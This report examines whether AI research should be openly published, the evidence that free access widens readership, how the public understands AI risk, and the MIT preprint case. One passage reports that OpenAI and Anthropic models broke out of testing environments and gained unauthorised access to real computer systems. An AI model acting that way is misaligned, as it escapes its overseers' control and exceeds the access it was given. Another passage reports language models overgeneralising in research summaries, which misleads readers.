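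A better objection is that companies can share methods without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an agreement under which its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its *Progress Update* announced plans to try sharing with companies outside the group. Companies can privately share details that would be dangerous to publish. But university researchers and small developers can't take part unless invited, and the public can't see what is shared. AI companies also fear that working together on safety will attract antitrust investigations, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Publishing a method for everyone would probably look less like a private deal between competitors.

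This argument is mainly about publishing private findings. Large AI companies can afford journal subscriptions, so removing paywalls would help only small developers and independent researchers.

### Bostrom's worry about racing

Bostrom gave the most detailed early analysis of whether AI developers should share their work. He treated openness about source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and goals and plans as separate choices. When he wrote "openness" without qualification, he meant releasing code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought this would do more good than harm in the short and medium term, mainly because useful technology would spread faster.

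He worried about the later stages of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader that needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system can wait if its lead is long, but if rivals are close behind, waiting may mean losing to a less careful team. Similarly, if safeguards make a system run at a hundredth of the speed, a developer will find it hard to accept them when a competitor won't. The more teams are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

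Openness about safety techniques is different because it doesn't, in itself, help lagging teams catch up. Bostrom called it "unambiguously good", provided it didn't reveal too much about other things. He also welcomed openness about goals, since developers have less reason to cut corners if they expect to share in a rival's success.

He was less sure about openness on capabilities, meaning what a system can do and how soon a better one may arrive. This openness would help governments and the public prepare. But he cited a simple mathematical model in which knowing more about rivals' capabilities made the race more dangerous, even when nobody learned more about how to build the systems. A plausible reason is that a team is more tempted to skip precautions when it knows a rival is close.

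Ideas published long before the final stage of the race would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness might do little to make the race closer. A developer could start out open and become closed later. But Bostrom argued that if a developer can reverse its openness, nobody can rely on that openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

Bostrom reasoned from assumptions rather than data, and he called his conclusions tentative. Even safety researchers disagreed about them. Discussing an earlier version of the paper in *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that many people feared secrecy would concentrate power in a few hands. Bostrom shared some of that concern and thought openness would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits.

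Secrecy also hasn't prevented a race among AI companies. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says open approaches still seemed to be on the rise in 2017. Companies have since become more secretive, yet Lawfare describes the leading ones as "hypercompetitive". The race might be even closer, though, if they shared everything.

Bostrom's argument gives little reason to restrict most AI ethics research, though the question is harder for technical safety methods. A study showing that a hiring program discriminates against older applicants, for example, doesn't help anyone build a more powerful system.

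### When safety work also makes systems more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of overlap between safety and capabilities research. People compare a model's answers, and training then steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers intended it to make models follow human wishes, but it also turned language models into useful chatbots, which brought in money and encouraged more work on capabilities. Publishing RLHF therefore spread a safety method and sped up the race to build more capable AI. Benchmark results from Ren and colleagues suggest that such overlap is common, since some of what developers call safety is hard to distinguish from general ability.

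This weakens the case for publishing every safety method, but the risk varies with the type of work. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rival countries might cooperate. They asked whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or let someone do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judged shared safety protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems to be less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. General-purpose research software might help someone build a better model, but a way to confirm how much computing power a company used to train one probably won't. They also suggested developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, because this would make weaknesses harder to hide. They were writing about cooperation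 between states, but the same questions apply to a company deciding whether to publish.

Withholding a method may also achieve less than it seems to. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported on discussions held in 2019, after OpenAI limited its release of GPT-2. They noted that other laboratories may be close to the same result, so not publishing might delay it by only a few months or years. Even researchers who knew the arguments disagreed about openness. In a survey of only 20 AI researchers, some favoured it in almost all cases, others favoured review before publication, and a third group preferred sharing among trusted people.

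### Open papers and open models

Campaigners sometimes use "openness" to mean public access to AI models rather than to research papers. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in 2023, had 1,821 signatories, including the Meta scientist Yann LeCun and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison". They endorsed open science and independent research, but mainly defended openly available AI models against the view that only tight corporate control could keep the public safe.

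Arguing that research should be free to read is different from arguing that AI models should be openly released. People who download an open model can run it, modify it and remove its safeguards, while reading a paper about the model's failures teaches them what went wrong without giving them the model. Someone can therefore consistently oppose releasing a powerful model and still want every study of its risks to be public.

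## Does free access carry research beyond universities?

Free papers appear in news stories and Wikipedia articles more often than paywalled ones, and an experiment with physiology journals showed that removing a paywall brings in more readers. It is less clear that free access causes the extra coverage, because free papers also differ from paywalled ones in other ways. Most of the evidence comes from journal articles across all fields, and only some of it applies to AI research.

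### Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors are less likely to cite a paper they can't open, so Wikipedia is a natural place to look for an effect. In *Amplifying the Impact of Open Access*, Teplitskiy, Lu and Duede (2015) checked which of 4,721 journals, the most heavily used in each of 26 fields, the English Wikipedia referred to. After adjusting for field and for impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal, they found that the odds of a reference were 47% higher for open-access journals than for paywalled ones.

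Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose Wikipedia has a 10% chance of citing a paywalled journal. The odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Raising them by 47% gives 0.163, which is a chance of about 14%. If the chance started at 50%, the same increase in odds would raise it to about 60%.

This study treated each journal as either open or closed, so it missed free articles in hybrid journals and copies that authors had posted in archives. *Open Access Improves the Dissemination of Science* (Yang, Shoaib and colleagues, 2023) instead compared individual articles. It included 261,230 articles that the English Wikipedia cites and an equal number that it doesn't, chosen from the same journals, years and fields. After adjusting for age, field, citations and the journal's rank, it reported that open-access articles had 64.7% higher odds of appearing in Wikipedia.

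Yang and colleagues' statistical model allows the advantage of free articles to shrink with age. The 64.7% figure is for an article one month old, but the youngest article in the sample was a year old. Their coefficients imply that a free article's odds of being cited are a little over a quarter higher at one year, 10% higher at four years and no higher by about ten years. Half the cited articles were more than 17 years old. Without any adjustment, 50.4% of the cited articles were free, compared with 49.7% of the others.

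That near-tie doesn't contradict the 2015 result. When every article in a journal is free, comparing its cited and uncited articles can't show any benefit from free access. Editors may still favour such journals over paywalled ones. Yang and colleagues add that, within a given journal, being free seems to help an article modestly while it is new and hardly at all later.

### News stories and policy documents

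Schultz (2021), in *All the Research That's Fit to Print*, looked at articles published from 2010 to 2018 in journals with high, medium and low impact factors. News outlets mentioned free articles more often than paywalled ones, whether the free articles were in fully open journals, in hybrid journals or available as archived copies. Mentions of free articles dipped in 2018 but still exceeded those of paywalled articles.

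The largest study, *Evaluating open access advantages for citations and altmetrics (2011–2021)* (Taylor, 2026), covers 33.2 million journal articles. Taylor works for the company behind the databases he used. He divided the figure for free articles by the figure for paywalled ones, so a result of 2 means the figure for free articles was twice as high. The gap depended heavily on the field.

| Free articles compared with paywalled ones | Engineering and technology | Social sciences | Humanities |
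|---|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one news mention | About 2.5 times | Mostly under 1.5 times | Mostly under 1.5 times |
| Average number of news mentions | Nearly 4 times | Mostly under 2 times | Mostly over 2 times |
| Share with a Wikipedia citation | Over 2.5 times | About equal | About equal |

Taylor has no separate category for AI. Technical safety research is probably most like engineering, and much AI ethics research is more like social science or the humanities. If Taylor's pattern holds for AI, free access makes the least difference to coverage of ethics and social research, where most of the remaining paywalls are.

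The ratios also make the effect look bigger than it is. In most years, fewer than 2% of engineering articles got any news coverage, so nearly all the free ones got none.

The gap between free and paywalled articles in policy citations has grown. Free articles from 2011 were 1.6 times as likely as paywalled ones to be cited in a policy document, and those from 2019 were 2.1 times as likely. Taylor suggests that officials are slowly moving away from a habit of citing long-established journals. Policy documents cite social science articles comparatively often. They cited about 5% of the free ones from 2011 and 4% of the paywalled ones, compared with less than 1% of both free and paywalled engineering articles.

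Some of the mentions are hardly signs of public interest. From 2016, a partly automated site that blogged about astronomy preprints roughly doubled the advantage that free papers in the physical sciences had in blog mentions. One paper on the properties of asteroids had 25,000 Wikipedia citations because thousands of asteroids have their own pages.

Counts of news mentions do not show how a reporter found a paper or whether a paywall would have stopped her. According to *Making science public*, a review of research on science journalism, it is unclear how much journalists use open research or what encourages them to use it.

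### Why free papers might get more attention anyway

All these comparisons are open to confounding, in which some other factor affects both of the things being compared, so that they go together even if neither causes the other. The most likely factor here is how striking a paper is. Authors may pay to make their best work free to read, and reporters may cover that work because it is good.

One disputed case involves *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In 2004, authors could pay the journal $1,000 to make an article free immediately, while other articles became free after six months. Eysenbach (2006), in *Citation Advantage of Open Access Articles*, followed 1,492 articles, including 212 that authors had paid to make free immediately, and found that researchers cited those 212 more. He adjusted for the authors' past record, country, funder and other factors.

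Davis (2007), in *Citation advantage of Open Access articles likely explained by quality differential*, replied that the two groups of articles differed from the start. The journal had put 3.3% of the free articles and 1.4% of the others on its cover. Its editors could read every article, so free access is unlikely to have influenced their choice. The press had covered 15% of the free articles and 8% of the others.

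Such a gap can arise even when access has no effect, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a journal publishes 2,000 papers, 200 of them striking. Reporters cover half of the striking papers and 5% of the ordinary ones, regardless of whether a paper is free. Authors pay to make 60% of the striking papers and 30% of the ordinary ones free to read.

The free group then has 120 striking papers and 540 ordinary ones. Reporters cover 60 of the striking papers and 27 of the ordinary ones, or 13% of the group. The paywalled group has 80 striking papers and 1,260 ordinary ones. Reporters cover 40 of the striking papers and 63 of the ordinary ones, or 8% of the group. A researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that free access had raised the rate of coverage by more than half.

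Articles can also become free because they are prominent, for instance when a colleague posts a widely discussed paper. Taylor recorded whether each article was free in February 2023, so an article that became free after newspapers covered it counts as free. The pandemic probably also widened the gap in news coverage between free and paywalled articles. Publishers made many COVID-19 papers free because they were urgent, and reporters covered them for the same reason. Free articles from 2019 had on average 3.1 times as many news mentions as paywalled ones, and those from 2020 had 4.7 times as many.

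Some evidence points the other way. Taylor reasoned that if authors mainly made their best papers free, the citation advantage should shrink as free papers became common. It did shrink overall, though not in every field. The advantage in news mentions barely changed. Between 2011 and 2020, free articles grew from a third of all articles to over half, yet they were always more than twice as likely as paywalled ones to be mentioned in the news.

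This is evidence against the simplest confounding explanation, but others remain possible. For example, funders often require free access to the work they pay for, and well-funded research may be more newsworthy.

Dehdarirad and Karlsson (2021), in *News media attention in Climate Action*, found that free papers on climate change had more news mentions even after adjusting for author, journal, institution, funding, readability and topic. Such adjustments deal with several rival explanations, but researchers can adjust only for what databases record, which doesn't include how surprising a result is.

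### A randomised trial

Randomly choosing which articles are free avoids the problem, because striking papers end up in both groups. Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, did this with the American Physiological Society in 11 of its journals. Between January and April 2007 they made 247 new articles free on publication, while the other 1,372 stayed behind the usual one-year paywall. Authors could opt out, but none did.

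Over the first six months, the free articles had 89% more downloads of the full text as a web page and 42% more as a PDF. They also had 23% more visitors, estimated by counting internet addresses. Downloads of the abstract alone fell by 24%, probably because people without a subscription could go straight to the article. These figures exclude known robots, which would have nearly doubled the rise in web-page downloads.

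The extra readers did not lead to extra citations. Nine to 12 months after publication, other researchers had cited 59% of the free articles and 63% of the paywalled ones. After adjustment, free articles had 5% fewer citations, with a margin of error from 19% fewer to 10% more. The trial could not rule out a small citation advantage for free articles, but it ruled out the differences of 200% or more that earlier studies had often reported.

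A year is a short time to collect citations. In *Open access, readership, citations*, Davis (2011) extended the trial to 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities and followed the articles for three years. The 712 free articles were again downloaded more and reached a broader audience than the 2,533 paywalled ones, but they were not cited more. In at least the physiology journals, the paywalled articles had become free after a year, which would have made any later difference harder to see.

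Davis's explanation was that people who write papers mostly work at universities that already subscribe. The extra readers would then be people who use research but seldom publish it, such as practitioners. If he is right, free access reached people who had lacked it, which is good for the public. The trial doesn't prove this, since nobody can tell from an internet address who is reading or why. Some of the extra visitors may have been academics who found the free copy more convenient.

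The trials measured downloads and citations, not news stories or Wikipedia references. They provide good evidence that free access causes more reading, but the evidence that it causes more coverage still comes from the comparisons above.

Other factors besides free access were also associated with more downloads in 2008. Articles that the publisher or society had promoted with a press release had 65% more PDF downloads, and reviews of existing research had twice as many as other articles. Only five articles had a press release, and nobody chose them at random, so the 65% is a rough guide at best. Still, a charity with a small budget might wonder whether to spend it on a publication fee or on publicity.

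### The dispute over citations

Citations are weak evidence of public reach, but publishers often use them to promote open access, as ACM did when it reported 70% more citations for its free articles. *Is the open access citation advantage real?* (Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman, 2021) reviewed 134 studies of whether open-access articles are cited more. Of these, 64 reported an advantage, 37 did not, and most of the rest found one only in part of their data.

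Studies that account for authors choosing which articles to make open access tend to find smaller effects. Ottaviani (2016), in *The Post-Embargo Open Access Citation Advantage*, used articles that became free automatically when an embargo ended, so authors did not choose which ones were free. He found up to 19% more citations, with larger gains for articles that were already well cited. *The state of OA* (Piwowar, Priem and colleagues, 2018) describes another study that used a statistical model to remove the effect of authors' choices and found 8% more citations. An 8% gain is within the 2008 trial's margin of error, but ACM's 70% is far outside it, so most of ACM's figure probably reflects which authors chose open access.

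### Who reads free reports, and why

The best evidence on what people outside universities do with free research comes from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government. In 2011 they made their reports free to download and began asking each person who downloaded one how they would use it. Hicks, Zullo and colleagues analysed about 1.6 million answers from people in the United States in *Widespread use of National Academies consensus reports by the American public* (2022).

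The researchers used keyword searches to build a list of 64 uses, such as preparing a class or helping a relative. Two people then independently read a sample of answers and kept only those they both placed in the same single category. The researchers trained BERT, a Google language model, on these examples and used it to sort the rest. In tests on six broader groups, BERT chose the right one 89% of the time. Its accuracy on the full set was probably lower, because the two readers had left out the ambiguous answers.

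About half the answers (48%) concerned education or research, 18% public administration and similar work, 10% personal use and 6% professional use. In another 17%, people said little more than that they wanted to read the report or learn about its subject. Doctors and nurses who planned to use a report in treating patients gave 1.7% of the answers, and journalists and others writing about a report gave 0.6%. Thousands of answers came from veterans working on disability claims, and about 400 came from pastors and chaplains, some of whom wanted a report on dying.

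The 48% includes schoolteachers and school administrators, so it doesn't measure university use alone. Only 29% of the answers came from university email addresses, though some academics no doubt used personal ones. People answered the question for fewer than a quarter of downloads, but those who did resembled other users in location and type of organisation. They described what they planned to do, and some may never have opened the file. The study had no paywalled group for comparison, so it shows that a wide public wanted these reports but not how many of those people a paywall would have kept out.

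National Academies reports are easier for outsiders to use than most research. Committees of experts write them, often for a government agency, to summarize what is known about a practical question, so readers don't have to find the individual studies and decide which to believe. The two most popular reports were about teaching science in schools and the future of nursing, topics directly relevant to large professions. The reports are still demanding to read, and Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Strong Demand for Open-Access Science* (2022) calls them "densely scientific".

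When Doshi, Hicks and colleagues described the work on a London School of Economics blog, a reader objected that the reports were rewritten science and that nobody really knew whether non-experts read journal articles. One of the researchers agreed that very little was known about this.

Older estimates that Hicks and colleagues collected suggest that academic papers themselves have a smaller but real audience outside universities. One study estimated that about a quarter of the use of free research platforms in Latin America came from outside academia. The US National Library of Medicine estimated that the public made up a third of the users of Medline, its index of medical papers, after it became free in 1997.

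In *The societal impact of Open Science*, Cole, Kormann and colleagues (2024) searched for evidence of what open access does for society and found 28 relevant studies. Of these, 22 measured engagement with the texts, five dealt with policy and two with health. None documented a gain in public education or awareness.

### How far this applies to AI

A study of AI policy written by an expert panel for legislators is much like a National Academies report and could have a similar mix of readers. A conference paper on adversarial robustness is unlike those reports, and the Latin American estimate of a quarter is probably too high for it, because the platforms studied there covered many subjects of more everyday interest.

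The comparisons of free and paywalled work also leave out much of AI research. Taylor counted only journal articles, and Yang and colleagues excluded conference papers. Since nearly all machine-learning conference papers are free, there is no paywalled group to compare them with, and removing paywalls elsewhere won't bring them any new readers. Comments on proposed AI rules often cite preprints, so free papers reach regulators. But the commenters may have cited preprints because the field publishes that way, rather than because preprints are free.

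The trial results are most relevant to hybrid journals. If free access had the same effect on an *AI & Society* article about automated welfare decisions as on one in a physiology journal, it would bring perhaps a fifth to a quarter more visitors in the first six months. The gain would be smaller for articles already posted as preprints, though some journalists are wary of relying on them.

Researchers could use ACM's move to open access to study the effect of free access further, because authors did not choose which of the older paywalled papers became free. They could compare how often news stories, Wikipedia and policy documents cited those papers before and after the change, using papers that already had a free preprint as the comparison group.

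## Does open research help the public understand AI?

Removing a paywall brings a paper more readers, but researchers know much less about what those readers learn. Research on public views of AI fills only part of this gap because it mostly measures attention or belief and rarely tests understanding.

Attention means noticing a subject. Belief is what someone thinks is true or likely, though many polls ask for opinions instead, such as whether AI is developing too fast. Someone who understands a finding can explain what the researchers did and how far the result applies. A person may think there is a 70% chance of an AI catastrophe without being able to give an argument for it, while someone who knows all the arguments puts the chance at 5%. So neither a rise nor a fall in public worry shows that people understand AI better.

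### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reported that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%.

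The change was smaller than those figures suggest. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle answer when all are put in order, so it could move only by jumping from one midpoint to another. One person moving up a range could have raised it by 20 points. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people in the analysis, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The researchers also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the 70% figure leaves out the possibility of governments stepping in.

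The audience was also unusual. About 180 people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only 89 of them completed both surveys. Of those 89, 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording.

There was no control group, such as people who answered both surveys but spent the hour at a different lecture. Some people may have changed their answers because they had thought again, or because they felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Still, 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them, which is unlikely to be chance, so the event probably raised estimates for at least some of the audience. The second survey came straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

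People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Of these 15 newcomers, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but a persuasive speaker could also produce it. They didn't ask people to explain any of the arguments, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

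### Experts who read safety texts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar test on 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Each person read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

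Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Field's study is better designed than the Harvard survey because it used random assignment and a baseline text, but its groups were small. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts took less than five minutes to read. The result is consistent with the Harvard survey, where people who already knew the subject well also changed little.

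However, many of Field's experts were unfamiliar with safety research. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. A short text therefore won't necessarily change someone's mind just because the subject is new to them.

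People who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those who said they knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Respondents also rated their own familiarity rather than being tested on it.

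Surveys of the general public have the same weakness. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults how much they felt they knew about AI. The share who answered "a great deal" or "a good amount" was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026. The public may still have learned about AI during that year, because learning more about a subject can make people realise how little they knew.

### What the news selects

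Most people hear about AI research through the news, if at all, so editors' choices affect which risks they know about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language coverage from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to find the harms described in each article and sort them into seven categories. This left 12,385 articles that reported at least one harm.

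Social, economic and environmental harms, such as job losses, appeared in 37.3% of the American articles and 44.6% of the South African ones. British outlets reported slightly more often on deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to technical safety research, appeared in only 20.0% of American articles. Over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency received the least coverage overall.

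Allaham and colleagues compared this coverage with the documents behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing lists of AI risks. Misinformation was more prominent in the news than in those documents, where it ranked last of the seven categories, though 46% of the documents mentioned it. The team concluded that reporters favour tangible effects on society, while researchers also pay close attention to technical failures. The comparison is rough, because someone compiling a list of risks tries to include everything and a reporter usually writes about one event.

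Outlets can also cover the same category of risk in very different ways. In the United States, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets. The right-wing articles included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets covered the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial-recognition match, and mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour. Both groups of readers might conclude that AI is biased but disagree about whom it harms.

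*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, is a separate analysis that uses the same news database and period as this study but covers 27 countries and sorts the harms differently. Because the two studies use overlapping material, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be. In the larger sample, 50.6% of the articles reporting harms covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 7.2% covered existential risks.

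The 7.2% is less reliable than the figures from the six-country study. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 in the six-country study but only 0.60 across all the categories in the larger one, on a measure that combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its labels are right. The researchers then kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases. Both studies also left out most of the articles they had identified, often because of a paywall, so they mainly describe news that is free to read. Both end almost two years before existential risk became a major news story.

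### Papers, people and the surge of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He had previously worked at its rival OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, put the post's views at over 150 million two days later. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so the figure is a very loose measure of attention.

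Coxon's warning was not new. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the panic began when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Those estimates had been free to read for years. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similar disaster. Most people had no reason to look up these figures until Coxon, whom they had never heard of, resigned.

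Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many others had not. One possible reason is that Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic by leaving two months before they would have become his, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he could no longer gain from talking up the company's value. Another is that he had support inside the company. People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. Readers didn't need to be able to judge a technical paper to judge whether an insider seemed sincere.

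Published findings may have helped too. Earlier that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS. People who had heard about those incidents may have found Coxon's fears easier to believe. Attention then grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). With so many causes, nobody can say how much each contributed. Most likely, a person set off the surge and earlier publications gave reporters material to explain it.

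The surge is also relevant to a debate about how to communicate AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argued that talking to people directly about existential risk would not build the public movement needed to demand action. Coxon's post showed that such talk can attract enormous attention, though that is easier than building a movement. Forlini's impression was that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

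### Where American opinion stands

AP-NORC polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September, just over two weeks after Coxon's post. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

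The September panic does not seem to explain the 64%, since opinion was much the same before it. In February, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that it was moving too fast. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026, after improving for two years.

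These polls used different wording and samples, so comparing them could miss a shift of several points in either direction. For example, 16% of people in the Pew survey were unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. The question about pace may also miss a change in belief. Someone who already thought AI was moving too fast because of job losses would give the same answer after starting to worry about extinction. The polls do rule out a large jump in the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast.

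### Three trials of AI tutors

People also need to understand what AI could do for them, and a single study on this can mislead as badly as a single news story. Three randomised trials of AI tutors came out in 2026: Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* in June, *One Click Away* by Oreopoulos and Low in August, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* by Liu and colleagues in October.

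| Trial | Who had the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Students in Sierra Leone, in teacher-led sessions over eight weeks | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, through the Khan Academy learning site | Small gains, much like those from the site without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues | Students of 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower |

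A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a student in the middle of the group who gains 0.26 standard deviations ends up ahead of about 60% of the others. A fall of 0.37 would leave the same student ahead of only about 36%. Both effects are large enough to matter to a school.

A head teacher who read only the first trial might buy an AI tutor for every class, since Google DeepMind put the gain at more than a year of typical progress. Someone who read only the second would probably decide that AI tutors make little difference, and a university dean who read only the third might ban them. Each would be relying on a randomised trial, which is usually good evidence, but if all three assumed their trial's result was true of AI tutors in general, at least two of them would be wrong.

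Together, the trials suggest that a better question is how students use the tutor. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. But the trials also differed in the students' ages, the product and the measure of success, so they can't show that teachers made the difference. Averaging the highest and lowest results would give a figure close to zero, which describes neither place. The Sierra Leone average also hides variation among students, because stronger students gained most.

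Who ran each trial also matters. Google DeepMind was testing Google's own product, which is a reason to want independent trials as well, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Readers can compare favourable and unfavourable results only if both are published.

### What a good summary adds

Few people have time to find three trials and work out why they disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does this kind of work for research on AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and, like the National Academies reports, it is free to read. Its main weakness is that it came out in February, so it doesn't cover the summer's incidents or newer studies.

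Shorter summaries lose more detail, even when the researchers write them. Field's abstract says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results section, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and many more had at least heard of it. The Harvard abstract gives the medians of 50% and 70% but leaves out that the mean rose six points and that most people didn't change their answers. A reporter with free access to both papers who read only the abstracts would get the first finding wrong and exaggerate the second.

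A short plain-language summary can avoid this. For the Harvard study, it could be one sentence: 89 people who chose to attend a talk on AI and extinction were already worried, about a third of them became more worried, and nobody tested whether the change lasted. This needs no statistics and is harder to misread than the medians.

Chatbots can now produce such a summary of any paper in seconds. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries from ten language models for conclusions broader than the original scientific texts supported. For instance, a summary of the university tutor trial would be too broad if it turned "tutor access lowered final grades in these courses" into "AI tutors lower grades".

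Most of the models overgeneralised in their summaries, even when the researchers asked them to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages may no longer hold, but this type of error is still worth checking for.

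In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. When a chatbot summarizes a free paper, a reader who doubts the summary can open the paper and see whom the researchers studied. If the paper is paywalled, a reader without a subscription may have only the abstract to check the summary against.

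## What happens when research is public before it is checked?

Peer review gives readers limited assurance that a paper is sound. Reviewers often catch statistical mistakes, missing comparisons and conclusions that go beyond the results. But they seldom see the raw data or repeat an experiment, so invented data can get past them if the tables look plausible. Some also rush their reviews, and the technology news site 404 Media reported that reviewers had used ChatGPT as a shortcut, partly because they have so many papers to assess.

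Much AI research reaches the public as preprints, either without peer review or well before it. arXiv's volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't peer-review them. Delays matter especially in AI, because developers may have replaced the model a paper tested by the time the review ends.

### The MIT preprint

In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described the introduction of an AI tool for inventing materials at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the preprint claimed that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials. It also reported 39% more patents and 17% more product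 innovations, but said the scientists were less happy in their work.

The paper soon became well known. Futurism noted that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered it. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* reported that MIT had promoted the work and that it had impressed a Nobel laureate in economics. It may also have reached Congress. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report of 27 March 2025, on how generative AI is changing work, among its documents on the case.

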